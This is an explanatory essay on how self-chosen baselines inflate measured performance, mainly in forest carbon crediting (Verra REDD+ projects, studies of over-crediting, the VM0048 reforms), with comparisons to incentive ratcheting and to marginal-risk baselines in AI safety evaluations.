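# Self-set baselines and their manipulation, from forest carbon credits to AI safety evaluations

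## What a baseline does and how it can be inflated

A baseline, or reference level, is what people compare a result against to judge how well an actor performed or how much risk it added. Baselines are used wherever a payment or permission depends on a difference rather than a total. A company that protects a forest earns carbon credits for the difference between the number of trees that fell and the number that would have fallen without its protection. Sales staff earn commission for beating a target. AI developers judge some of their new models similarly, by how much danger a model adds to what already existed.

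In many of these schemes, the actor being judged chooses the baseline, models it or can influence it. Actors with such a self-set baseline have an incentive to manipulate it, because changing the baseline is often easier than improving performance. Whether they do so is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case.

The correct baseline is usually the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the project, payment or model. In *The Additionality Double Standard*, Salzman and Weisbach point out that any demonstration of the counterfactual is speculative because it never occurs. They write about carbon offsets, which are emission cuts that one party pays for elsewhere and counts against its own emissions. They add that neither side of the trade has a reason to get the counterfactual right. The seller can charge less for doing what it was going to do anyway, and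 the buyer, unlike customers in most markets, is happy with the lower price even if it gets nothing real in return.

Baselines also differ in when they are set. An ex ante baseline is predicted before the period under judgment, while an ex post baseline is based on measurements taken during or after it. With an ex ante baseline, a landowner knows from the start how much forest it must save before it earns any money, but the baseline is only as accurate as the forecast. An ex post baseline uses data instead, such as what happened in similar forests over the same years, but the landowner doesn't know the target until those data are available. *How do we set the reference levels for REDD payments?* (Angelsen, 2008), a chapter on plans to pay developing countries for reducing deforestation, mentions a proposal to do this for whole countries by waiting until the end of the period, when the figures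 for economic growth and commodity prices are available, to estimate what government policy achieved.

### The reward formula

Most crediting schemes reduce to one line:

reward = price × (baseline − observed emissions)

Suppose a forest would have lost 1,000 hectares without protection. With a protection project, it loses 800, so the project has saved 200. But the developer claimed a baseline of 2,000, so the scheme credits it with 2,000 − 800 = 1,200 hectares. Hectares stand in for emissions here. At $10 a hectare, the developer collects $12,000 instead of the $2,000 it earned. The over-crediting, meaning the credits issued beyond what the real reduction justifies, is 1,000 hectares.

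That excess equals the claimed baseline minus the counterfactual. If B is the claimed baseline, C the counterfactual and O the observed loss, the excess is (B − O) − (C − O) = B − C. Because the observed loss cancels out, the developer receives credits for 1,000 unearned hectares whether it protects the forest well, badly or not at all. If it had done nothing and 1,000 hectares had been lost, it could still have sold credits for 1,000 hectares. If it had made matters worse and 1,500 hectares had been lost, it could still have sold credits for 500.

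Inflating a baseline doesn't change the developer's incentive to save an extra hectare, which earns $10 whether the baseline is honest or inflated. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, write a planner's payment to a factory in the same form, as a bonus multiplied by output above a quota. If the two deal only once, and the factory operates at all, changing the quota just shifts a lump sum between them, and only the bonus affects how much the factory produces. With carbon credits, however, an inflated baseline can raise emissions as well as waste money, because the buyer uses the credit as a licence to emit. In Salzman and Weisbach's example, companies under a cap of 100 tons may emit 105 if they pay for a cut of 5 elsewhere. If that cut would have happened anyway, the payment raises total emissions above the cap.

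People also use the word "baseline" for different things, which confuses arguments about inflation. Angelsen distinguishes the historical baseline (what happened over some past period), the business-as-usual baseline (what would happen without the scheme) and the crediting baseline (the level below which payment starts). The first is a record, the second is an estimate, and the third is a largely political decision. Negotiators may set the crediting baseline below business as usual so that a country contributes some reductions unpaid, or set it generously to persuade a country to join. If it is above business as usual, the scheme issues credits that took no effort to earn, which critics call "hot air". This can happen in open negotiation without anyone being deceitful.

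### Three routes to an inflated baseline

The developer in the example needs some evidence for its baseline of 2,000 hectares. Suppose the project covers 10,000 hectares, and over the previous period one neighbouring district lost 10 percent of its forest while another, along a new road, lost 20 percent. The developer can support its figure by *choosing a favourable comparison group*, here the district with the road, and every figure in the application is true. Forest carbon projects that pick their own reference areas face this choice. The reference period can also be chosen favourably. Angelsen warns that this choice can dramatically affect the business-as-usual scenario, and that countries might opt for whichever period maximises their payments. He was writing about a regime still under negotiation, so he was warning about what countries could do, not reporting what they had done.

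A developer can also inflate a baseline by *forecasting pessimistically*, even with a fair comparison district. The developer can accept the district that lost 10 percent and predict that forest loss will speed up because of more settlers, higher beef prices and a new road by the third year. Each assumption may be defensible by itself, but all of them raise the baseline. Such a forecast is also hard to refute afterwards. If the forest loses 800 hectares instead of the predicted 2,000, the developer can say that the protection worked, but the result would look the same if the forecast had been too high. Only outside evidence, such as losses in similar forests with no project, can distinguish the two explanations.

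An actor can inflate a baseline by *changing behaviour while the baseline is being measured*. If a regulator announces that the average clearing over the next three years will become the baseline, a landowner can clear quickly for three years and then stop. The record is accurate and follows the prescribed method, but the forest is gone. This is the only one of these manoeuvres that itself causes the harm the scheme exists to prevent.

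### Honest error, adverse selection and false reports

A baseline can be above the counterfactual without anyone having manipulated it. Angelsen describes a pattern known as the forest transition, in which a country begins with a lot of forest and little clearing. Clearing then accelerates, slows as forest becomes scarce, and finally gives way to regrowth. Extrapolating from past clearing therefore sets the baseline too low for a country early in this sequence (he names Papua New Guinea and the Democratic Republic of Congo) and too high for a country late in it. These errors run in both directions across a mixed group of countries, so if the baselines of a great many projects all err upward, innocent error becomes an unlikely explanation. It remains possible, because a scheme whose members are mostly late in the transition would err upward without manipulation.

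Adverse selection occurs when a voluntary scheme attracts mostly those whom its baseline happens to favour. Suppose a regulator assigns each of ten landowners a baseline of 1,000 hectares of clearing. Without the scheme, five would clear 600 hectares each and the other five 1,400, so the baseline is right on average. The five low clearers sign up because each receives 400 hectares of credit for changing nothing. The others would have to cut their clearing by 400 hectares before earning any credit, and most stay out. If all five do, the scheme over-credits by 2,000 hectares, even though no landowner influenced the baseline. Hurley (2011), in *REDD+ within the Post-Kyoto Climate Change Regime*, draws on the economists Joseph Aldy and Robert Stavins to describe the same problem in carbon crediting, where the most profitable projects are the most likely both to go ahead without credits and to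 win them. Having someone else set the baseline does not solve this problem, because the actor can still decide whether to take part.

A uniform rule can also favour some participants after everyone has joined. In Hurley's example, the vaccine alliance GAVI began a programme in 2000 that paid countries $20 for each child they immunised above a baseline, which GAVI adjusted every year. An evaluation found that the rule rewarded countries with growing populations and low starting coverage. Reaching one more child cost an estimated $23 where half the children already had their vaccines, and $53 where 80 percent did.

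A developer can also *misreport the result*, the other term in the formula. With an honest baseline of 1,000 hectares, it could report that it lost no forest when it lost 800. This could earn it at most 1,000 hectares of credit, less than the 1,200 that the inflated baseline produced. Misreporting is also easier to catch than an inflated baseline, because a satellite image can show that 800 hectares are missing but not how much forest would have existed without the project.

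### The ratchet effect

The natural remedy for a generous or outdated baseline is to update it from recent performance. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. Under this practice, a better result brings the enterprise a higher reward now but a more ambitious target later. According to Freixas and colleagues, economists and the managers of centrally planned firms had long recognised that firms therefore underproduce to avoid demanding schemes in the future, a response called the ratchet effect.

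In a two-year example, a factory can make 100 units a year without strain, or 120 with extra effort that costs it $4 per additional unit. The planner pays $10 for every unit above target and deducts $10 for every unit below. The first year's target is 100. Under the updating rule, the second year's target is the first year's output.

| Rule and plan | Output, year 1 | Bonus, year 1 | Target, year 2 | Output, year 2 | Bonus, year 2 | Cost of effort | Net gain |
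|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, full effort in both years | 120 | $200 | 100 | 120 | $200 | $160 | $240 |
| Updated target, full effort in both years | 120 | $200 | 120 | 120 | $0 | $160 | $40 |
| Updated target, effort only in year 2 | 100 | $0 | 100 | 120 | $200 | $80 | $120 |
| Updated target, effort only in year 1 | 120 | $200 | 120 | 100 | −$200 | $80 | −$80 |

The factory works at full capacity if its target is fixed, but if the second year's target is set to the first year's output, it does best to idle through the first year. If the two outputs are y₁ and y₂, the bonuses under the updated target add up to 10(y₁ − 100) + 10(y₂ − y₁), which is 10(y₂ − 100). The first year's output cancels out, so the factory would get no reward for its effort that year.

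A planner has reason to update the target because a fixed one overpays. Once the factory has made 120 units, the planner knows what it can do, yet under a fixed target goes on paying $200 a year for effort that costs $80. Freixas and colleagues assume in their model that the planner cannot bind itself in advance, which they think is closer to real practice than earlier models in which it could. A planner that promised to ignore what it learned would later want to break the promise. But updating also gives the factory a reason to hide what it can do. Partial updating is a compromise. If the target rises by only half of the first year's surplus, an extra unit in year 1 earns the factory $10 at once and costs it $5 a year later. The remaining $5 still covers the $4 of effort, so the factory makes the extra unit, but the target stays out of date for longer.

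A landowner whose next baseline is this year's clearing has the same reason to postpone conservation. Clearing extra forest while a regulator measures the baseline goes further, because the landowner deliberately worsens performance instead of just delaying improvement.

*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) estimates the size of this effect among the sales staff of CCU, Chile's largest drinks producer. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of the sales units set goals as they saw fit, and some raised them much more sharply than others after good sales. The company then moved these units to a public formula: 25 percent of last month's sales, 15 percent of the month before, 10 percent of the month before that, and 50 percent of sales in the same month a year earlier. These weights add up to one, so an extra crate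 sold today still raises later goals by one crate in total. The change reduced ratcheting for staff under the most demanding supervisors and increased it for others. The researchers used this variation to estimate that one standard deviation less ratcheting raised sales by 19 percent on average. Daily sales also slowed as salespeople neared their monthly goal, and fell by 27 percent once they had passed 120 percent of it. This second finding is weaker evidence, because commission at CCU stops rising at 125 percent of the goal, which would discourage a late push even without ratcheting.

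Other evidence points the opposite way. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys to test for the effect among senior managers and executives. Targets rose after good years, but managers who had performed well found their next target easier, and the study rejects the ratchet effect for this group. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, roughly as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects that nearly disappeared when they introduced labour market competition. Bojilov and colleagues note that CCU faces little such competition. A rising target therefore does not by itself show that anyone is holding back, since that depends partly on whether the actor can believe promises about future targets and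 whether it has alternatives.

### Which direction flatters the actor

An actor has reason to push the baseline in whichever direction makes its results look better. Where a scheme rewards a reduction, as with emissions, a higher baseline makes the reduction look larger, so the forest developer wants a high one. The factory wants a low one because it is rewarded for an increase. Schools are in the factory's position when they are judged by their pupils' progress from earlier scores, since a good result this year makes next year's target harder. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, examined such schemes and found compelling evidence of ratchet effects, with smaller distortions in schools that had fewer years in which to influence a pupil's results.

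The assessment of AI models brings the sign back to where it was for forests, although the subtraction runs the other way round:

marginal risk = risk with the model − baseline risk

A higher baseline makes the model look safer because it leaves a smaller difference. The developer's reward is more likely to be permission to release the model, or to release it with cheaper safeguards, than a payment per unit, which is rare. The developer often grants this permission itself.

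A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Several leading developers have voluntarily published one since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under such a framework. *Pre-deployment evaluation* is testing a model before release, partly to see whether it has reached a threshold.

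Risk can also be judged against a fixed limit, without a relative measure. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrast AI with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An airline cannot meet that limit by comparing itself with a worse airline. AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk instead, and several of their frameworks allow comparison with competitors' models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) criticise comparison with competitors, but they consider marginal risk a generally sensible approach and easier to measure than absolute risk, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on them.

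The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes a safety threshold. Suppose the risk of some kind of attack, on an invented scale, is 10 in a world without modern AI, 25 with the models already available, and 30 with the new model. The new model adds 20 points compared with the world without modern AI but only 5 compared with existing models, so it would exceed a threshold of 10 added points only under the first baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this choice and finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use. The paper also warns that, with the later baseline, each model may appear incrementally safe while the accumulated risk becomes unacceptable.

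A developer that picks 25 has not necessarily inflated the baseline. People can already use the other models, so 25 may be the correct counterfactual if the question is what this one release changes. The baseline is inflated if the evidence supports only 15, for example because the other models are less capable than the developer assumes or their safeguards work better. Finding out requires measuring the other models as carefully as the new one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing new models with existing tools, but acknowledges that most current evaluations do not do this systematically.

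## Forest carbon projects that chose their own reference areas

Companies and individuals who want to offset their emissions can buy credits from projects that protect tropical forest. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. These projects are usually called REDD+, short for Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation. Verra, an American non-profit, runs the Verified Carbon Standard, which has certified more of them than any other scheme. In the first generation of projects, whose rules Verra is now replacing, each developer chose the area whose past deforestation would determine the project's baseline.

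### From reference area to credits

A developer began by choosing a methodology, a rulebook for calculating the baseline. Most projects used VM0006, VM0007, VM0009 or VM0015, which Verra had approved for unplanned (largely illegal) deforestation. VM0006 was meant for accessible landscapes with many small, scattered clearings, but the four overlapped enough to give developers a choice.

The developer then chose a reference area, broader than the project site, and used satellite images to measure how much forest it had lost over roughly the previous ten years. The site's own history could not be used because Verra required the site to be fully forested at the start, which left almost no past clearing to extrapolate. The reference area was supposed to resemble the project in features such as slope, elevation, land tenure and the causes of clearing. *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines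 compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) compares how close the match had to be under different Verra methodologies. Under VM0006 and VM0015, values generally had to be within 10 percent of the range found in the project. VM0007 allowed 20 percent, and VM0009 set no numerical limit.

Next, the developer projected the reference area's future losses, either by assuming that the historical average would continue or by fitting a trend line. VM0007 also allowed a forecast based on population growth. Some rules were cautious. Under VM0006, a developer who used a rising trend had to take the lower end of the forecast's 95 percent confidence interval and reduce the baseline further as forest in the project became scarce. VM0009 and VM0015 had no comparable statistical requirements for the forecast.

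Finally, the developer compared the baseline with the loss it observed inside the project. Suppose a reference area of 400,000 hectares lost an average of 8,000 hectares a year, or 2 percent. At that rate, a project of 100,000 hectares has a baseline of 2,000 hectares a year. If the project loses 500, the developer can claim credit for the other 1,500. At 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, this comes to 600,000 credits a year, before deductions for things like clearing that moved elsewhere. With a reference area that lost 1 percent a year, the same project would have half the baseline, 1,000 hectares, and earn 200,000 credits, two-thirds fewer.

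Under VM0007 and VM0015, the developer also mapped deforestation risk across a region that included the project. The developer then assigned the predicted clearing to the riskiest spots first, and counted only the clearing that fell inside the project towards the baseline, rather than applying the reference area's rate to the project in proportion to its size. West and colleagues point out that mapping algorithms can be equally valid by the usual tests and still put the clearing in different places, which gives the developer another opportunity to favour a profitable result.

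West and colleagues calculated baselines for four operating projects under each of the four methodologies. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest.

According to Verra, an accredited auditor validated the developer's baseline, and an auditor later verified the emission reductions before Verra issued any credits. The developer, who gained from a high baseline, hired and paid the auditor. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* that certification bodies also had a financial incentive to see more credits produced. Verra describes its system as ex post crediting because it issues credits only after the reductions have taken place. The observed forest loss was measured afterwards, but the baseline was a forecast made in advance, which developers normally kept for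 ten years.

Even a conscientious auditor could approve a baseline that was far too high, because following a methodology correctly does not make its forecast accurate. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of how well nine projects' models reproduced past deforestation. On a scale where 100 percent is a perfect match, the best model scored 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent. The paper adds that many baselines with scores this low counted as validated under the market's standards.

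### Estimating the counterfactual afterwards

Researchers can estimate the counterfactual from what happened over the same years in similar forests without a project. One way, called matching, is to pair each small plot inside a project with an unprotected plot in the same country that has a similar slope, elevation, travel time to a town and history of clearing. The forest loss in the matched plots is an estimate of how much forest the project area would have lost without the project.

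Another method is to combine several larger areas into a synthetic control, a weighted average whose past deforestation tracks that of the project. Suppose a site lost 10 hectares a year before its project began, while one nearby property lost 5 and another 15. Averaging the two properties reproduces the site's history. If they lose 8 and 20 hectares in a later year, the baseline is their average, 14. If the site loses 11, the project has saved 3 hectares, whatever its developer predicted. Both methods set the baseline ex post, so a fall in beef prices or a government crackdown that affects the whole region lowers the baseline as well as the project's losses.

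The two areas will rarely lose exactly the same amount of forest, even if the project does nothing. Researchers can estimate this background difference with placebo tests, in which they build synthetic controls for places that have no project and measure how large a difference arises. They consider a project's effect statistically significant only if its difference is larger than that.

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 12 Verra-certified projects, with controls built mostly from rural properties in Brazil's land register. Deforestation was consistently lower than in the synthetic control at four projects, but the difference exceeded the range found in the placebo tests at only one, Maísa. For 11 of the 12 projects, the developer's baseline predicted more deforestation than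 occurred in the synthetic control.

Brazil could have been exceptional. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) studied 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. These countries had no land register comparable to Brazil's, so for each project the researchers scattered 1,000 circular areas across the country and built the controls from those under similar deforestation pressure. They discarded five sites that had no good match. Of the remaining 26, six had significantly less deforestation than their controls, including four in Peru and none in Africa.

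Eighteen projects had enough public data to convert these results into credits. Their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent. This percentage is probably too low, because the calculation counts every project without a statistically significant reduction in deforestation as zero, and a small real effect can easily fail a significance test. The gap remains large without that assumption. On average, the Peruvian projects saved an estimated 686 hectares a year against baselines of 3,661, and the Colombian projects saved 49 against baselines of 2,550.

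The most favourable of these studies still found that most credits lacked support. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, used synthetic controls to evaluate 52 projects in 12 countries. They estimated that 13.2 percent of tradable credits reflected real reductions, and that 19 percent of projects met their reported emissions targets. According to iDiv, the German research centre where one of them works, 21 of the projects' 66 separate units had significantly less deforestation than their controls and 11 had more. It adds that most projects in Colombia had claimed a deforestation risk over ten times the researchers' estimate.

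### Two ratios for 44 projects

Because such studies cover different projects and use different data, Swinfield and colleagues combined six of them. They used both West studies, the one by Tang and colleagues, two matching studies led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño, and a matching analysis of their own. The six cover 44 projects, or 45 percent of those producing credits by 2020. For each project, Swinfield and colleagues averaged the available estimates of how many hectares it had saved and compared the average with the number the project had certified.

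Deforestation was lower than in the controls at 36 of the 44 projects, but the reduction was statistically significant at only 12 of the 42 projects with more than one estimate. The other eight projects lost more forest than their controls, one of them significantly. The certified saving was significantly higher than the estimated saving at 32 of those 42 projects. Only three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more than they claimed.

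Swinfield and colleagues summarise the over-crediting with two ratios. The mean ratio across projects was 4.1 (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0), so a typical project achieved about a quarter of what it had certified. The aggregate ratio was 10.7 (5.4 to 26.5), so the projects as a group had certified almost 11 hectares for each hectare they saved. Four hypothetical projects show how both ratios can be true.

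| Project | Hectares certified | Hectares saved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 800 | 100 | 8 |
| D | 500 | −50 | none |
| All four | 1,500 | 150 | 10 |

The mean of the three individual ratios is 4, while the aggregate ratio is 10. They differ partly because the mean gives project C the same weight as A and B, although C certified eight times as many hectares. They also differ because project D lost more forest than its controls, so it has no meaningful ratio and is left out of the mean. In the aggregate, D's claim raises the numerator and its excess forest loss lowers the denominator.

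Both reasons apply to the real projects. The mean excludes projects that lost more forest than their controls, so it describes a typical project among those that saved something. Size also matters a lot, because a few of the largest issuers made some of the most exaggerated claims. When Swinfield and colleagues left out the nine largest, the ratio for the rest fell to about 4.0. The mean is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing one project at random, but the aggregate better shows what the credits did for the climate.

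### How reference areas differed from projects

Developers had to supply maps of their reference areas, and Swinfield and colleagues managed to digitise them for 17 projects. Their main example is project 958 in Peru. Its reference area lay immediately outside the project, but the two forests were different. The average travel time to the nearest healthcare facility, which the researchers use as a measure of access to markets, was 13.8 hours from the reference area and 25.5 hours from the project. Forest covered 78 percent of the reference area when measurement of its past losses began, and 95 percent of the project when it started. People are more likely to clear forest where it is easy to reach and where others have already cleared some, so the reference area was under more pressure. The plots that the researchers matched to the project were scattered across Peru but had almost the same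 access and forest cover as the project.

The other reference areas tended to differ in the same direction. The researchers divided each difference in averages by the typical spread of values within the two areas, and treated a result above 0.25 or below −0.25 as a real imbalance. Across the 17 projects, the median difference was −0.30 for travel time and −0.42 for initial forest cover, and both were statistically significant. For 82 percent of the projects, the reference area included places that were easier to reach than anywhere in the project.

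The evidence on deforestation is weaker. Past deforestation rates did not differ significantly between the reference areas and the projects. The reference areas lost a median of 0.69 percent of their forest a year, 1.69 times the 0.41 percent lost by the matched controls, but with only 17 projects this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). Swinfield and colleagues also say they measured loss in the reference areas over the historical reference period, but in the controls over the later life of the project. The difference may therefore partly reflect a change in deforestation over time, which would have made a forecast wrong even with a perfect reference area.

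They also tried to work out how much of the over-crediting came from the choice of reference area and how much from the forecast. For the same 17 projects, they started with their own estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its components one at a time with those the developers had used.

| Basis of the estimate | Avoided deforestation, median % a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls, public satellite data throughout | 0.18 | |
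| Developers' own figures for loss inside the projects | 0.20 | +2% |
| Developers' reference areas instead of matched controls | 0.64 | +57% |
| Reference-area loss scaled to imitate developers' own maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Developers' certified forecasts | 0.95 | +78% |

The scaling in the fourth row is an assumption. Developers seldom state in their project documents how much deforestation they measured in their reference areas, so the researchers estimated it by multiplying the satellite figure by 0.58, the typical ratio of developers' figures to satellite figures inside the projects. Without that adjustment, forecasting accounts for about 40 percent of the gap instead of 78 percent. Most of the individual steps were not statistically significant in this small sample, and Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about the split. The split still suggests that better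 reference areas alone would not have closed the gap, because the forecasts also added a large error.

### The industry's objections

The dispute became public in January 2023, when the *Guardian* reported that more than 90 percent of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra replied with a technical review in which it called both West studies "patently unreliable". It was less critical of the earlier Guizar-Coutiño study, which had found that projects reduced deforestation by 47 percent in their first five years.

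Verra complained, among other things, that the methods give different results. For the same 12 Brazilian projects, West and colleagues found lower deforestation at a third, while Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found it at 92 percent. Tang and colleagues also report stronger results in Brazil and Africa, where the West studies found little or no effect. These differences are a good reason to distrust any single estimate of what one project achieved, but they are a much weaker defense of the credits. The studies' estimates range from almost no forest saved to a little, and the developers had claimed far more. West and colleagues note that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues estimated deforestation at 0.2 percent a year in the projects and 0.4 percent in the matched areas. That difference is close to West and colleagues' own estimates for Peru and Africa, and well below what the developers claimed.

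Verra also argued that the West studies had chosen their controls without considering forest type, farming practices and other local causes of deforestation, had built each control from as few as one to nine areas, and had probably picked places under no serious threat. If so, the comparison would understate how much deforestation the projects had prevented. West and colleagues had tried to avoid this in their six-country study by selecting controls whose surroundings were losing forest at about the same rate as the project's surroundings. Verra replied that the area around an intact forest may also have had little clearing so far, even if a threat is approaching.

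Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference of this kind. Swinfield and colleagues concede, for example, that travel time to healthcare is an imperfect measure of land's value to a farmer or logger. But they cite a later analysis in which Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that a hidden factor would need several times the influence of the strongest measured one to undermine the finding of over-crediting. The estimated excess could therefore be smaller if Verra is right, but it is unlikely to disappear.

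The researchers mostly used public satellite maps of forest loss that cover the whole tropics, while developers trained their own maps on local conditions. Critics of the 2023 West study also argued that the public maps miss deforestation. A map that missed clearing in the control areas would underestimate how much forest would have been lost without the project, making the developers' baselines look too high.

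Swinfield and colleagues tested this inside 36 projects where both kinds of measurement were available. The European Union's map of tropical moist forest showed a median loss of 0.26 percent a year, compared with 0.17 percent in the developers' own figures. The objection would require the public map to show less deforestation than the developers' figures, not more. When only lasting conversion of forest to other land was counted, the two did not differ significantly.

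This test is limited because it could not cover the reference areas, which lacked published figures, and because it used a different map from the 2023 West study and Tang and colleagues. Both studies relied on Global Forest Change, which Verra considers unsuitable because it records the loss of any tree cover, including plantations. But the finding of over-crediting does not depend on that dataset. In the 17-project comparison, Swinfield and colleagues used only the European map for their own estimate and still found avoided deforestation of 0.18 percent a year, where the developers had certified 0.95 percent.

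Other critics said researchers had compared their estimates with the wrong claims. Verra pointed out that it issues credits for verified reductions, while the *Guardian* had used the developers' more optimistic predictions from before the projects began. Everland, a company that markets REDD+ credits, argued in Ecosystem Marketplace's *Science vs West* that the West study had attributed higher baselines to projects than they used. These objections matter for the 6.2 percent figure, which rests on predicted credits, but not for the ratios of 4.1 and 10.7, because Swinfield and colleagues took the certified savings from the projects' own documents.

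The six evaluations are not fully independent, because five of them share at least one author with the Swinfield study. Several of that study's authors are also trustees or founders of Canopy PACT, an initiative to bring scientific methods into nature-based credit markets. The exception is the study by Tang and colleagues, who used their own controls and presented their results as more favourable to the projects than earlier work, so their finding that roughly one credit in eight was justified is valuable corroboration.

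### Forecasting error or inflation

Brazil provides the best evidence that developers may have set baselines too high by honest mistake. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012 as the government acted against illegal clearing. Eleven of the 12 projects in the 2020 study had based their baselines on historical deforestation, typically a ten-year average that included the worst years. When deforestation fell in the project areas along with the rest of the region, developers could claim carbon credits for reductions the government had achieved. West and colleagues attribute part of the gap between baselines and synthetic controls to this decline. A developer could have followed the rules and wrongly expected past deforestation rates to continue. The same rule would have produced too few credits if deforestation had unexpectedly risen.

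However, the decline had been under way for about four years when the earliest of these projects began in 2008, so developers could see that a ten-year average was already out of date. Many projects also claimed a start date well before the year they were certified and collected credits retroactively. Some developers may therefore have known how much forest the region had lost in the first years of their "forecast" before an auditor approved it. They could easily have used this knowledge to choose a generous baseline, but that doesn't show that any of them did.

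The same standard also allowed more conservative baselines. The Suruí project, in an indigenous territory, based its baseline on a model developed with the community instead of on past averages. It was the only one of the 12 projects whose baseline was lower than the deforestation in its synthetic control. This comparison may be unreliable, because the Suruí control poorly reproduced the territory's earlier deforestation in the researchers' tests.

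The Brazilian explanation also does not fit the six countries in the 2023 study well. They had no similar nationwide fall in deforestation after their projects began, yet their baselines were also much too high. West and colleagues suggest three causes that may have combined: developers misjudged future threats, the ten-year rule kept outdated baselines in place, and some developers inflated their baselines to sell more credits. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

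Adverse selection could produce the same pattern without manipulation. Conservationists have long tended to protect remote land that few people want to clear, and developers may have chosen such forests because they were intact or cheap to protect. If a methodology lets them use a deforestation rate from more accessible land, the most remote projects earn the most credits even though they prevent the least deforestation. This would explain why the errors are so consistently upward, although developers still had to choose the accessible reference area.

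The strongest sign that developers chose their baselines deliberately is their choice of methodology. Swinfield and colleagues found that the methodology used to issue credits greatly overestimated the forest saved by most projects, while another approved methodology, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible result. For four projects, the VM0006 methodology produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. If developers had chosen at random among methodologies whose results can differ fourteenfold, some would have ended up with low baselines, but few did. This is what one would expect if developers looked for the most generous rules. But the studies rely on satellite data and published project documents, which would look the same whether a developer calculated several baselines and kept the highest or used the methodology its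 consultants knew best.

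## Rules that took the baseline away from forest project developers

Verra responded to the evidence of over-crediting by releasing VM0048 in November 2023. This methodology is replacing the four older ones for unplanned deforestation, and Verra announced that it would manage the setting of baselines itself. California had already tried using regional averages as baselines for managed forests, and some newer rules measure the baseline in similar forests during the project. Each of these rules blocks some ways of inflating a baseline, but developers still decide which land to enrol and when.

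### A regional total divided by a map

VM0048 starts from a whole country, state or province, which Verra calls a jurisdiction. A contractor estimates how much forest the jurisdiction lost over the previous ten years. Verra assumes that the average rate will hold for the next six years, as it explains in *REDD Has Never Been Easy*. A contractor also maps the risk of clearing, using factors such as past deforestation and the distance to roads, rivers and towns, and distributes the predicted loss across the map according to that risk. A project's baseline is the share of the predicted loss that falls inside its boundary.

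Suppose a state loses an average of 50,000 hectares a year, and the map places 600 of them inside a remote project of 100,000 hectares. The developer's baseline is then 600 hectares a year, whereas under the old rules the developer could have picked a reference area that lost 2 percent a year and claimed 2,000 hectares. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by a firm that rates carbon credits, compares the regional total to a pie that all the projects share. In this state, their baselines can't add up to more than 50,000 hectares a year.

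The people who calculate the baseline no longer work for the developer either. Verra hires them, and they have no direct financial stake in the number of credits, which Swinfield and colleagues consider a substantial improvement. According to Verra's *Activity Data Availability*, outside reviewers check the historical figures and the finished map, and anyone who finds an error in the provisional version has three weeks to report it. This consultation could still push baselines up a little, because developers have a reason to report errors that make their share of the predicted clearing too small, but not errors that make it too large. Raising a developer's share would take predicted clearing from unprotected forest, which nobody represents in the consultation.

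Landowners now gain little by clearing extra forest to raise the baseline. Clearing an additional 1,000 hectares raises the ten-year average by only 100 hectares a year, and the map would probably assign most of that increase to other people's land.

The forecast remains a weakness. In the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso, the average for 2009 to 2018 became the baseline for 2019 to 2024. Verra released the final maps in June 2025, after the period they covered had ended. Satellite data could have shown how much forest the two states had lost by then, but the formula uses only the older average. Every project in a state therefore received too high a baseline if clearing fell below that average, or too low a baseline if clearing rose above it, even though no developer had influenced the figure.

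Swinfield and colleagues point out that measured deforestation in jurisdictions without a crediting programme has differed from predictions of this kind by up to 100 percent. Such errors would bias the system if jurisdictions tended to join when people expected clearing to fall, or if the prospect of joining led to a temporary burst of clearing, but not if jurisdictions joined at random. Calyx Global notes that deforestation has been declining in parts of the Amazon, although Verra's working assumption is that few jurisdictions currently have a meaningful downward trend.

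Developers still control other numbers in the calculation. They select the emission factor, which converts hectares of forest into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Raising it from 400 to 500 tonnes per hectare produces 25 percent more credits without any change to the map. They also monitor forest loss inside their own projects, a practice Calyx Global has identified as a source of bias.

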